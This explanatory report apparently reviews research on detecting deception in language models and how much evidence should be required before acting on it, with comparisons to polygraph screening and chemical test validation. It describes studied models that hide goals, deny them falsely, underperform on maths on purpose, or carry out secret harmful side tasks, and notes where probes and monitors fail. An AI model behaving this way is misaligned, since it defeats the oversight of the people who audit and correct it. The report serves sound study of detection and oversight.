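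A model's beliefs may differ between conversations, but researchers often establish what it believes in one and assume that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop that claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it call itself Gemini again. They conclude that the instructions may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case its answer was honest, even though it looks like a lie. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the simpler explanation that it was just following instructions.

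Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key contains errors. One popular dataset contains questions about dangerous science, and a wrong answer is labelled a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check the answer key, its answers differed from the key on 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled as honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but a detector tested on this data could be penalised for correct classifications.

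### Workarounds and their limits

One workaround is to look for statements that a model believes are false, whatever its motives. These are easier to produce than strategic deception. A tester could also question a model about its conduct and check the replies for such statements, which would catch some strategic deception indirectly. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but a tester still has to know what the model believes and decide whether a sentence in a short story counts as false.

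Another way to label examples is to use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the reasoning states an intention to mislead, the label is usually clear. But every deceptive example will then contain a stated intention to mislead, so a detector could pass the test just by recognising those words. The test wouldn't show whether the detector works on a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

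Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted flaw, but they then have to show that the model knows about its flaw. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. The ordinary version, with no planted flaw, wrongly confessed on four of 22 questions about its objectives and training, including whether it had a hidden objective.

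Smith and colleagues also consider collecting cases from real use, and training a detector on simple lies in the hope that it will work on complex ones. Detectors may well generalise this way, as many other machine-learning systems have, but researchers need examples of complex deception to test whether they do.

All of these workarounds also leave a circularity in place. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method could already expose.

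How much this objection matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it is useful even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". The objection seriously undermines the strong hope. It matters much less for the weak one, because a reviewer can check whether flagged transcripts contain bad behaviour without determining what the model believed.

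About 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent groups discussed these problems in San Francisco on 13 February 2026. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed that any serious paper or deployment should do five things. Three match checks described earlier: specify the target, establish ground truth, and test the method on data unlike its training data. The other two are to state the assumptions the method depends on and the kinds of input researchers have tested it on.

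The participants most favoured a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to detect the deception. They rated transcripts of models simply told to lie among the least informative options. They also thought that a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, must meet a higher standard than a research paper when it makes safety claims.

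### Where probes have failed

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the standard probe wrongly flagged many passages of fiction as deceptive, and it cites earlier work that found the same with role-play. In one test, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The paper tentatively suggests that the probe responds to a mismatch between the answer and the role, in this case a truthful answer from someone whose job is to hide the truth. A probe trained with an instruction to tell outright lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

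The wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5 per cent. On ten test sets for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The probe that performed best across all ten sets had a mean of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, which a developer could not do.

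A fairer test used synthetic examples of 16 types of deception, each with a probe designed for it in advance. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 types but was among the three best on only eight. A developer should still choose a probe for the kind of deception it most wants to detect, but the improvement may be small.

An AUROC as low as 0.374 is tempting to read as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu shows how a flaw in training the probe can produce the same result. In a simple game, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Suppose researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the expected answer are identical in all of them, so the training data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals they are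 opposites, and therefore:

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

A probe that has learned the expected answer will mistake true for false and false for true when the model lies. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the truth. In another version of the experiment, two probes were both 100 per cent accurate on new conversations with allies, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with rivals. Testing the probes on additional honest examples would not have revealed this difference.

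The experiment used one game with one-character answers, and its prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. Training the probe also required labelled examples of lies, which Smith and colleagues say are missing where they matter most. Jayabahu does not claim to explain the 0.374. But the experiment still shows that a failed probe is not, by itself, evidence that a model is hiding something.

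Cooney and colleagues ran the most direct test of probes on hidden beliefs. They trained 13 models to conceal a belief and discarded training examples in which the model's reasoning did not clearly show it. One model assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. The researchers checked that the belief carried over to unfamiliar questions where gender mattered only indirectly. The gender models built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the belief 78 per cent of the time.

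Probes were fairly good at detecting lies that models were prompted to tell across 31 open models, and they tended to do better on more capable ones. They did much worse on the 13 trained models. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, and that of the probe used with the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge reading the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

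The standard probe's AUROC on these models was still 0.75, so it usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. Much of the sharp drop in its accuracy must have come from the threshold. The researchers had set it using ordinary text, and it no longer fell between the scores for lies and those for honest answers. A developer could recover some of the lost accuracy by setting a new threshold, but would need labelled lies from the same model to do so.

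Other white-box tools have a mixed record. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, a text-based one in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts.

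White-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had less rigorous training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples. One tool, which shifts a model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as a case where white-box methods failed to help an auditor. That overstates the result, and none of the tools was a deception probe. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could ignore or misread useful evidence from a tool, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools. In a later experiment, *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box methods helped an auditor find a planted racial bias, but one of them made a planted age bias harder to find.

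### A larger dataset and a narrower target

Hollinsworth and colleagues' *Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, is the strongest evidence so far for probes. It adopts the first workaround and looks only for knowing falsehoods. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed, the transcript shows that the statement is false and that the model had the information. These contextual falsehoods are easy to label, and the same labels work for any competent model. Labelling introspective falsehoods, such as a false denial of a hidden goal, requires knowledge about the particular model. The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and tested whether the probes would also detect introspective ones.

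The training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. Another 18 per cent include lies that models produced themselves, in deception games or under instructions and pressure to lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong, but they relied on another AI model's judgement to measure this.

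The first tests used AI agents doing office or system-administration work in two simulated environments. In some runs, the instructions also gave the agent a harmful side task to hide from the user. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "no" with its score for "yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in the two environments, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best outside monitors, which read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1 per cent false positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the strongest outside monitor.

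Those are good results at a fraction of the cost, but the comparison favours the probes in some ways. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and several leading commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the test data, which a developer could not do in advance. Every agent that misbehaved had been instructed to do so. In the longer environment, the probes raised false alarms until the researchers asked more specifically about a hidden side task.

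**Political falsehoods.** The test closest to naturally occurring deception used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Researchers had not induced this behaviour for an experiment. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, two of the probes flagged 86 to 100 per cent of the false answers, with at most 4 per cent false positives. However, the test counted only answers that an AI judge rated as clearly false or clearly true, which excluded 81 to 92 per cent of each model's answers. The judge also assessed only whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it to be false.

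In one test, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. A second model had no such goal and truthfully made the same denial. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them would have had no basis for telling the false denials from the true ones. On this test, the probe achieved 94 per cent recall and a 3 per cent false positive rate, the figures used in the earlier calculation of what a flag is worth.

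This shows that a probe can detect a lie that is invisible in the text, but not that probes usually will, because the 94 per cent comes from a single model that the researchers built themselves. They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models, and compared the probe with the much simpler method of asking each model whether it responded truthfully and measuring how much probability it assigns to "yes" and to "no". The table gives the share of lies that each method caught with the false positive rate held to 2 per cent.

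| What the model hides | Probe | Model's own yes/no probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| It promotes Bird Labs | 94% | 89% |
| It steers users away from harming animals | 50% | 35% |
| It assumes the user is a woman | 48% | 74% |
| It over-praises Anthropic researchers' work | 42% | 7% |
| It invents citations | 37% | 28% |
| It assumes the user is a man | 25% | 61% |
| It promotes itself | 17% | 43% |
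| It fails maths questions on purpose | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 40% | 39% |

The probe did better on four models and the simpler method on the other four. A developer could use both, but these results make it hard to justify a probe on accuracy alone. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each model, so a developer would have to repeat the work whenever it changed its model.

The result for the model that fails maths questions illustrates the ground-truth problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect the model did not believe it had a hidden goal when they asked about it. When they had it answer a maths question before asking, which it usually got wrong on purpose, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Another white-box tool missed nearly all the same lies, which supports their explanation, though both tools rely on the same internal activity and may share a blind spot. Without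 an independent measure of belief, researchers can explain away almost any miss by saying the model believed what it said.

The Bird Labs model pursues its goal only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. When they identified the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2 per cent of the model's denials. The researchers suggest that in that role the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing and might have wrongly cleared the model for business customers.

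*Telling FIBS* appears to contradict Cooney and colleagues, who found probes close to useless on seven of the same kinds of model. Part of the difference is that Cooney and colleagues' headline figures depend on a threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROC, which does not. On those seven kinds of model, the newer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the older team's best probe. The newer probe's more complex design may explain between about half and all of that gap. The teams also used different questions and training data, and the 0.94 comes from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning. The newer probe is probably better, but the table shows that at a low false positive rate it still misses most of the lies on most of the models.

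The training data has limits too. It is largely artificial, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe most of it as simple evaluations or settings that are unrealistic for a leading model. Only 5.5 per cent of the transcripts contain reasoning, although most leading models now reason before they answer. Almost none of the text came from the models under test. More data kept improving the probes on the agent tests, up to the full dataset. More variety did not help much. With 15,000 or more transcripts, the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. Variety may matter less than researchers assumed, or the 28 families may not differ much.

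### Which claims hold, and what each could support

All of these probe results come from open models because outsiders cannot see the activations of proprietary ones. A developer would have to repeat the tests on its own model before relying on any result in this table.

| Claim | Where researchers tested it | State of the evidence | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes detect lies that a prompt asks for | 31 open models answering trivia questions (Cooney and colleagues) | Supported, with typical balanced accuracy above 0.8 | Choosing which detectors to develop further |
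| Probes detect agents working on a secret task | Three large open models in two simulated environments (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Supported where the agent's instructions assign the task; thresholds not tested on new data | Sending flagged steps to a human or a more expensive monitor |
| Probes detect false denials of a hidden goal | Eight modified versions of Qwen3.6-27B (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Mixed, with recall from 5 to 94 per cent at a 2 per cent false positive rate | Investigating a flagged model further |
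| White-box tools help an auditor to find hidden behaviour | 56 models with planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Mixed; they helped on some models and trailed the best text-based tools | Adding them to an audit that already uses text-based tools |
| One probe detects every kind of deception | Ten test sets on Gemma 2 9B (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*) | Not supported | None |
| A score below chance means that the model has hidden the truth | A game with allies and rivals (Jayabahu) | Not supported; the way the probe was trained can produce the same score | Retraining the probe on labelled lies as well as honest answers |
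| A low score means that the model has no hidden goal | The Bird Labs model with free customers (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Contradicted; the probe missed nearly all the denials | None; it cannot justify a release |
| Probes detect strategic deception by a model that developed its own aims | No confidently labelled examples (Smith and colleagues) | Untested | None |

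## How much proof to require before acting

Srivastava and Sah's rule, under which a decision-maker acts only if confidence in the evidence exceeds a threshold τ, came with no value for τ. A comparison of costs supplies one. Write p for the probability of harm, L for the loss if the harm happens, s for the share of that loss that a protective measure would prevent, and C for the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when:

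p × L × s > C

The threshold is therefore the break-even probability, C / (L × s).

Suppose the loss is 100, in any unit, and a measure would prevent 80 per cent of it. If the measure itself causes a loss of 1, it is worth taking when the probability of the original loss is above 1/80, or 1.25 per cent; if it causes a loss of 50, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. The probe in the earlier worked example falls between these thresholds, because its flags were right 24 per cent of the time. Acting on one of its flags saves 0.24 × 80, or 19.2, on average. That justifies a measure that causes a loss of 1, such as having someone read the transcript, but not one that causes a loss of 50, such as cutting off a customer in the middle of a project. Whether the probe is good enough therefore depends on which measure the developer would take.

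### Working backwards from the decision

A team can also start from the cost of the measure and work out how good the probe must be and how much testing would show that it is. The table below keeps the probe's recall at 94 per cent and the base rate at 1 per cent. The last column gives how many independent honest transcripts the team must test without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is low enough.

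| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Highest tolerable false positive rate | Honest transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 75% | 3 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 6.6% | 44 |
| 50 | 62.5% | 0.57% | 525 |

The first row's requirement looks very lax because, at a base rate of 1 per cent, reading every transcript already saves 80 per cent of what it costs. The probe therefore only has to do slightly better than picking transcripts at random. With its false positive rate of 3 per cent, it meets the requirements in the first two rows but not the third.

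These calculations depend on the base rate, the share of transcripts that are deceptive, which a developer seldom knows. If only 0.1 per cent of transcripts are deceptive, about 3 per cent of the flags are right, and acting on a flag saves 2.4 on average. That still justifies a measure with a burden of 1, but no longer one with a burden of 10. A developer can start with the less burdensome measure and estimate the base rate from what its reviewers find.

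Evidence about how well a measure works matters as much as evidence about the harm. If human reviewers turn out to prevent only 10 per cent of the loss, the break-even probability for a measure costing 1 rises from 1.25 to 10 per cent. Researchers have put far more effort into whether probes detect deception than into how reviewers respond when a probe flags something, though both enter the formula in the same way.

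The threshold also depends on who calculates it. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss has reason to put L at 10. Its threshold for the measure costing 1 then rises to 12.5 per cent, and no evidence could make the measure costing 50 worthwhile to it, because that measure could save it at most 8. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold, even if the developer runs the test honestly.

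Reversible measures need less proof because they do less harm if the suspicion is wrong. For example, a developer can lift a one-week hold on a release but may never revive a cancelled product.

The rule helps least with catastrophes. If someone estimates the loss at 10 million, the measure costing 50 breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 160,000, and no evaluation can show whether the true probability is above or below that. People who disagree about the measure will disagree about p and L instead, so the formula can't settle the argument.

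### Whether to wait for more evidence

Much of the political dispute over AI is about what a government should do while p is unknown. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and wrote that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. The version on Stanford RegLab's site warns that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it addresses.

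*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Part of its argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and benchmarks are easier to run than studies of effects on society. A good record can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. The companies that regulation would affect also fund much of the research.

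They also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil-fuel interests later made similar arguments about the climate. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial, eventually wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

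Green's "always" goes too far. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all turned out to be right, so these cases show the harm delay can do when a danger is real, but not how often warnings about a new technology are right. A fair sample would include false alarms. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group. Their point about bias is stronger, because it holds even if everyone is acting in good faith. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to US regulators, describes a related danger called information capture. Regulated companies can gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply.

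### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing information.

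They propose 15 goals of this second kind:

- a government institute to study risks, and a register of the most advanced models;
- documents on each model's intended behaviour, computing power, security and shutdown procedures;
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent outsider, a plan to reduce the risks, and reports on what happens after release;
- access to these documents for the authorities, with a redacted version for the public, and power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors;
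- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reporting of incidents.

In February 2025 the paper credited the EU with meeting nine of the goals in full and five in part. It said Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up a testing institute.

Most of the goals concern documents because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opponent can use them in court. A developer that runs a deception probe and gets a bad result has created such a document, which it could have avoided by not running the probe. Unless a rule requires the test, concern about liability therefore discourages developers from finding out whether their models are deceptive.

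Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the requirements would burden developers. They answer that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The second is that documents will lead to stricter rules later. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

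That reply is convincing, but their argument about the burden of reporting is weaker. They call the downside of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with society-wide risks, but it should be compared with only the part of those risks that the paperwork would remove. A report that no official has the time or skill to read prevents almost nothing, so s is close to zero and even a small burden is too much. A reporting rule therefore needs funding for staff who can read the reports.

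### Where the two sides agree

By July 2025 the gap had narrowed. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani explains a paper he and 19 other scholars published in *Science*. They mainly argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". They want companies to disclose how they reduce risks, and governments to encourage outside testing before release, with the results published alongside details of the testers' time and access. They also favour legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Bommasani acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

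Several of these proposals closely resemble the goals of Casper and colleagues, who had called the 2024 text's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, "unworkably vague". The 2025 proposals are far more specific. Casper and colleagues had also complained that five of the 2024 text's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties, and the *Science* paper lists its authors' outside interests. The criticism may have prompted these changes, but the order of events is weak evidence that it did. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani for discussions, so either group could have influenced the other.

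Both men then joined the writing group for the second international review of AI risks, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the position the two men share in it is limited to describing this dilemma.

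Deciding when to act is usually easier if waiting brings better evidence, but Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and reliable testing before release has become harder. A government that waits a year could have more test results but less reason to trust them. In 2025, some developers added safeguards without waiting for proof, because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

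More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also pointed out that policymakers can help researchers by making developers more transparent and setting up reporting that generates evidence. There is now fairly wide agreement that cheap rules that produce information should be adopted before there is conclusive proof of harm, while expensive, hard-to-reverse restrictions need stronger evidence. The break-even formula gives the same result.

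The remaining disagreement is over expensive measures against harms that have never happened. Arvind Narayanan, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. This is a serious objection to any calculation that starts from p, but a weaker one to a calculation that starts from the break-even figure, since an official has to judge only whether the probability is above or below 1.25 per cent. For a measure costing 50, reasonable estimates may fall on both sides of the break-even figure. The official can still choose a reversible measure or pay for a better test, and can announce in advance which results would trigger the expensive measure. People may agree on how to respond to such results even if they disagree about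 whether they will ever occur.

### Whether a model's internals should decide

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against the view, held by some, that an AI system should not be permitted in a sensitive field until someone can explain how it works inside. The paper accepts that evidence from a model's internals is relevant, but calls it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition.

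Their first main reason is that a model's ability is uneven, so permission should apply to a particular use rather than the whole model. In one experiment, management consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on a task beyond the model's ability they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than colleagues without it. The second is that societies already rely on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. To be licensed, a surgeon needs training, examinations, monitored results and liability for malpractice, but not a theory of her own cognition, and she can lose the licence.

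Konrad and colleagues therefore propose six conditions for a high-stakes use: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition i gets a score vᵢ of 1 if it is present and adequately documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

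An excellent probe cannot make up for a missing monitoring plan. If a use meets all six requirements, authorities may consider it but don't have to approve it.

The rule is stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues rated five existing regimes, covering medicine, credit, hiring, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and each scored low on at least one condition. Medicine scored low on monitoring. The documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, or 9 per cent, included a forward-looking study of performance after release. A regulator that applied the rule literally would have to halt many systems, including some that probably do more good than harm. A regulator using the expected-loss rule would treat a missing condition as one more reason to lower s or raise L, and might still allow the use.

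Their best-known number comes from a clinical study, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between the detection of hazards in a model's internal activity and the model's output. They take this to show that understanding a model doesn't give anyone control over it. This is a fair argument against relying on white-box tools to correct a model's mistakes, but if anything it supports using them to detect mistakes, because the internal activity contained information that the output did not reflect. A developer that sends flagged transcripts to a reviewer needs the tools only for detection.

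The comparison with surgeons is also weakest for deception. Examining surgeons and monitoring their results works when bad surgeons produce visibly bad results, but a strategically deceptive model could do well on the examination and behave well wherever it expected monitoring. A surgeon can also lose their career over bad conduct, whereas liability for a model's conduct falls on a company. Finally, permission for a surgeon covers one person, while a developer can run the same model in many places at once.

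Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting the internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and say such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Probes have not yet been shown to be the only reliable signal, since the models' own yes-or-no probabilities detected about as many of the lies about hidden goals as probes did.

The proposal's six conditions apply to a hospital or a bank that puts a model to a specific use. They don't cover a developer, who has to decide whether to release the model before most of those users exist. If the model has a hidden goal, every user gets a model with that goal. The developer therefore needs some evidence about the model as a whole, but should never base the decision on that evidence alone.

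### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Governments have faced a similar choice about people. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses, from which an examiner infers whether a person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence at the request of the US Department of Energy, which used the test to screen staff with access to nuclear secrets. The review uses a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the reviewers thought polygraph screening could achieve.

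| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If the loss is 100 and a measure prevents 80 per cent of it, acting on a failed test would save 0.4 on average at the first threshold and 3.9 at the second. At the first threshold, even a measure costing 1 would not be worth taking. An official could still defend the test by arguing that the harm from losing nuclear secrets is far more than 100 times the cost of an investigation. That defence works for an investigation, which costs little, but not for ending someone's career.

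The evidence for the polygraph had weaknesses familiar to researchers who study deception probes. The National Research Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and provided little evidence about general screening. In the field, researchers often couldn't establish who had lied. People might also learn to defeat the test. Doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one, but security officers had no better test to use. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for employee screening, and that a failed test should at most trigger an investigation. It acknowledged that testing might still deter wrongdoing or prompt confessions, but only because people believed it worked.

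The Department of Energy took four years to change its polygraph rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the programme to March 1999, when the Department began screening about 800 people after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Congress then widened the programme twice. In December 2001 it ordered new rules and required the Department to take the coming review into account.

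The review appeared in October 2002. In April 2003 the Department proposed to keep its existing programme, with the energy secretary citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Two senior senators, Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, objected. That September the deputy secretary told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people affected from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The Department proposed a narrower programme in January 2005.

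The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), published on 29 September and effective from 30 October, ended general screening without a specific cause. Five grounds for a test remained: suspicious foreign links, two kinds of work with other agencies that require a test, random selection, and the investigation of a particular incident. The Department kept its policy against punishing anyone or denying access because of a test result alone. It expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

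The review clearly influenced this outcome, because a statute required the Department of Energy to consider it and the Department discussed it at each stage. It was not the only influence. In December 1999, before the review began, an earlier energy secretary had said that testing 800 people would be enough, and laboratory scientists had long opposed the programme. The Department also used the review selectively. To support random screening, it cited the review's remark that random tests probably deter people better than predictable ones, although the review's main conclusion was that screening wasn't accurate enough to rely on. The Department refused to abolish the test altogether because Congress had ordered it to run a polygraph programme.

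AI probes differ from polygraphs in several ways, some of which favour probes. A loyal employee who fails a polygraph comes under suspicion, while a false alarm on a transcript may take a reviewer only a few minutes to check. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with a spy. When a model lies about what it did, reviewers can check the log of its actions, which is a more accurate test than the probe. Polygraph examiners never had such a follow-up test, and no such log exists for a model's hidden goals.

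Other differences make AI harder to test. A test that misses one spy may catch another because they are separate people, but if a model has a hidden goal, every copy has it. A developer can apply the arithmetic of 10 in 10,000 to transcripts, because it can estimate how many are deceptive. It can't use that arithmetic to work out how likely a particular new model is to have a hidden goal, because there is no population of similar models from which to estimate the rate.

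### How regulators came to accept tests without animals

Chemical safety is a more encouraging case. Regulators need to know whether a substance causes allergic skin reactions, which toxicologists call skin sensitisation. A widely used test measures the lymph node response in mice. Replacing this test took years of validation.

In 2012 the OECD published a description of the biological steps that lead to an allergic reaction, according to IIVS's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitization (Based on OECD TG 497)*. The chemical binds to proteins and this activates skin cells, which then prime the immune system. Scientists generally agreed that no single laboratory test could cover all these steps, so they combined several. A "defined approach" is a set of tests and computer predictions with a fixed procedure for turning the results into a conclusion, so two laboratories with the same data should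 reach the same conclusion. One version uses three tests and adopts whichever result two of them share.

The project to write an official guideline started in 2017, led by the United States, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Health Canada, according to the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro's *OECD has published new guidelines* (2021). In April 2021, national coordinators endorsed the first edition of the OECD's supporting document, which sets out the basis for the guideline. The guideline itself, the OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), followed on 9 June. In October 2021, the European Chemicals Agency published advice on how companies could use it under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *‘Important milestone’* (2021). Acceptance came four years after the project started and nine years after the biology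 was described.

The OECD kept revising the guideline after adopting it, and replaced the original version in July 2023. The first version could be used to classify a chemical as a sensitiser or not and to estimate its potency. A later addition uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a starting dose for a numerical risk assessment (OECD, 2025). The regulators thus accepted the method for simpler judgements before accepting it for a more demanding one, much as a developer might use a probe to select transcripts for review before using it to block anything.

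The standard of proof was also practical, since the approaches only had to match the mouse test that regulators already trusted. The OECD's *Guideline No. 497* reports that they provide at least as much information as that test about whether a chemical is a sensitiser. For deception probes, the equivalent standard would be to match a text-based monitor on the same cases.

That comparison fails for hidden goals, because there is no trusted test for a new one to match. Biologists could also describe the steps from chemical to allergy, while AI researchers have no comparable account of how a model comes to deceive. Developers replace their models within months, and some models recognise tests, whereas a chemical stays the same for decades and doesn't respond to being tested. If validating a probe took nine years, or even four, the model it was built for would have been replaced long before then.

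Waiting was also much less dangerous for chemicals, because regulators could keep using the mouse test throughout those nine years. More mice died because of the delay, but it left no gap in protection. A developer waiting for a fully validated deception test has no established test to use in the meantime, so it has to decide what to do with the imperfect tests it has. It can still adopt the fixed procedure by writing down, before it sees any results, which tests it will run, how it will combine them and what it will do in response to each result.

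## How developers use evaluation methods in release decisions

Researchers usually publish an evaluation method first, and a developer then runs it on an unreleased model. The developer reports the result in a system card, compares it with a threshold in its safety framework, and then either changes its plans or goes ahead. Developers write part of this procedure down in advance in their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

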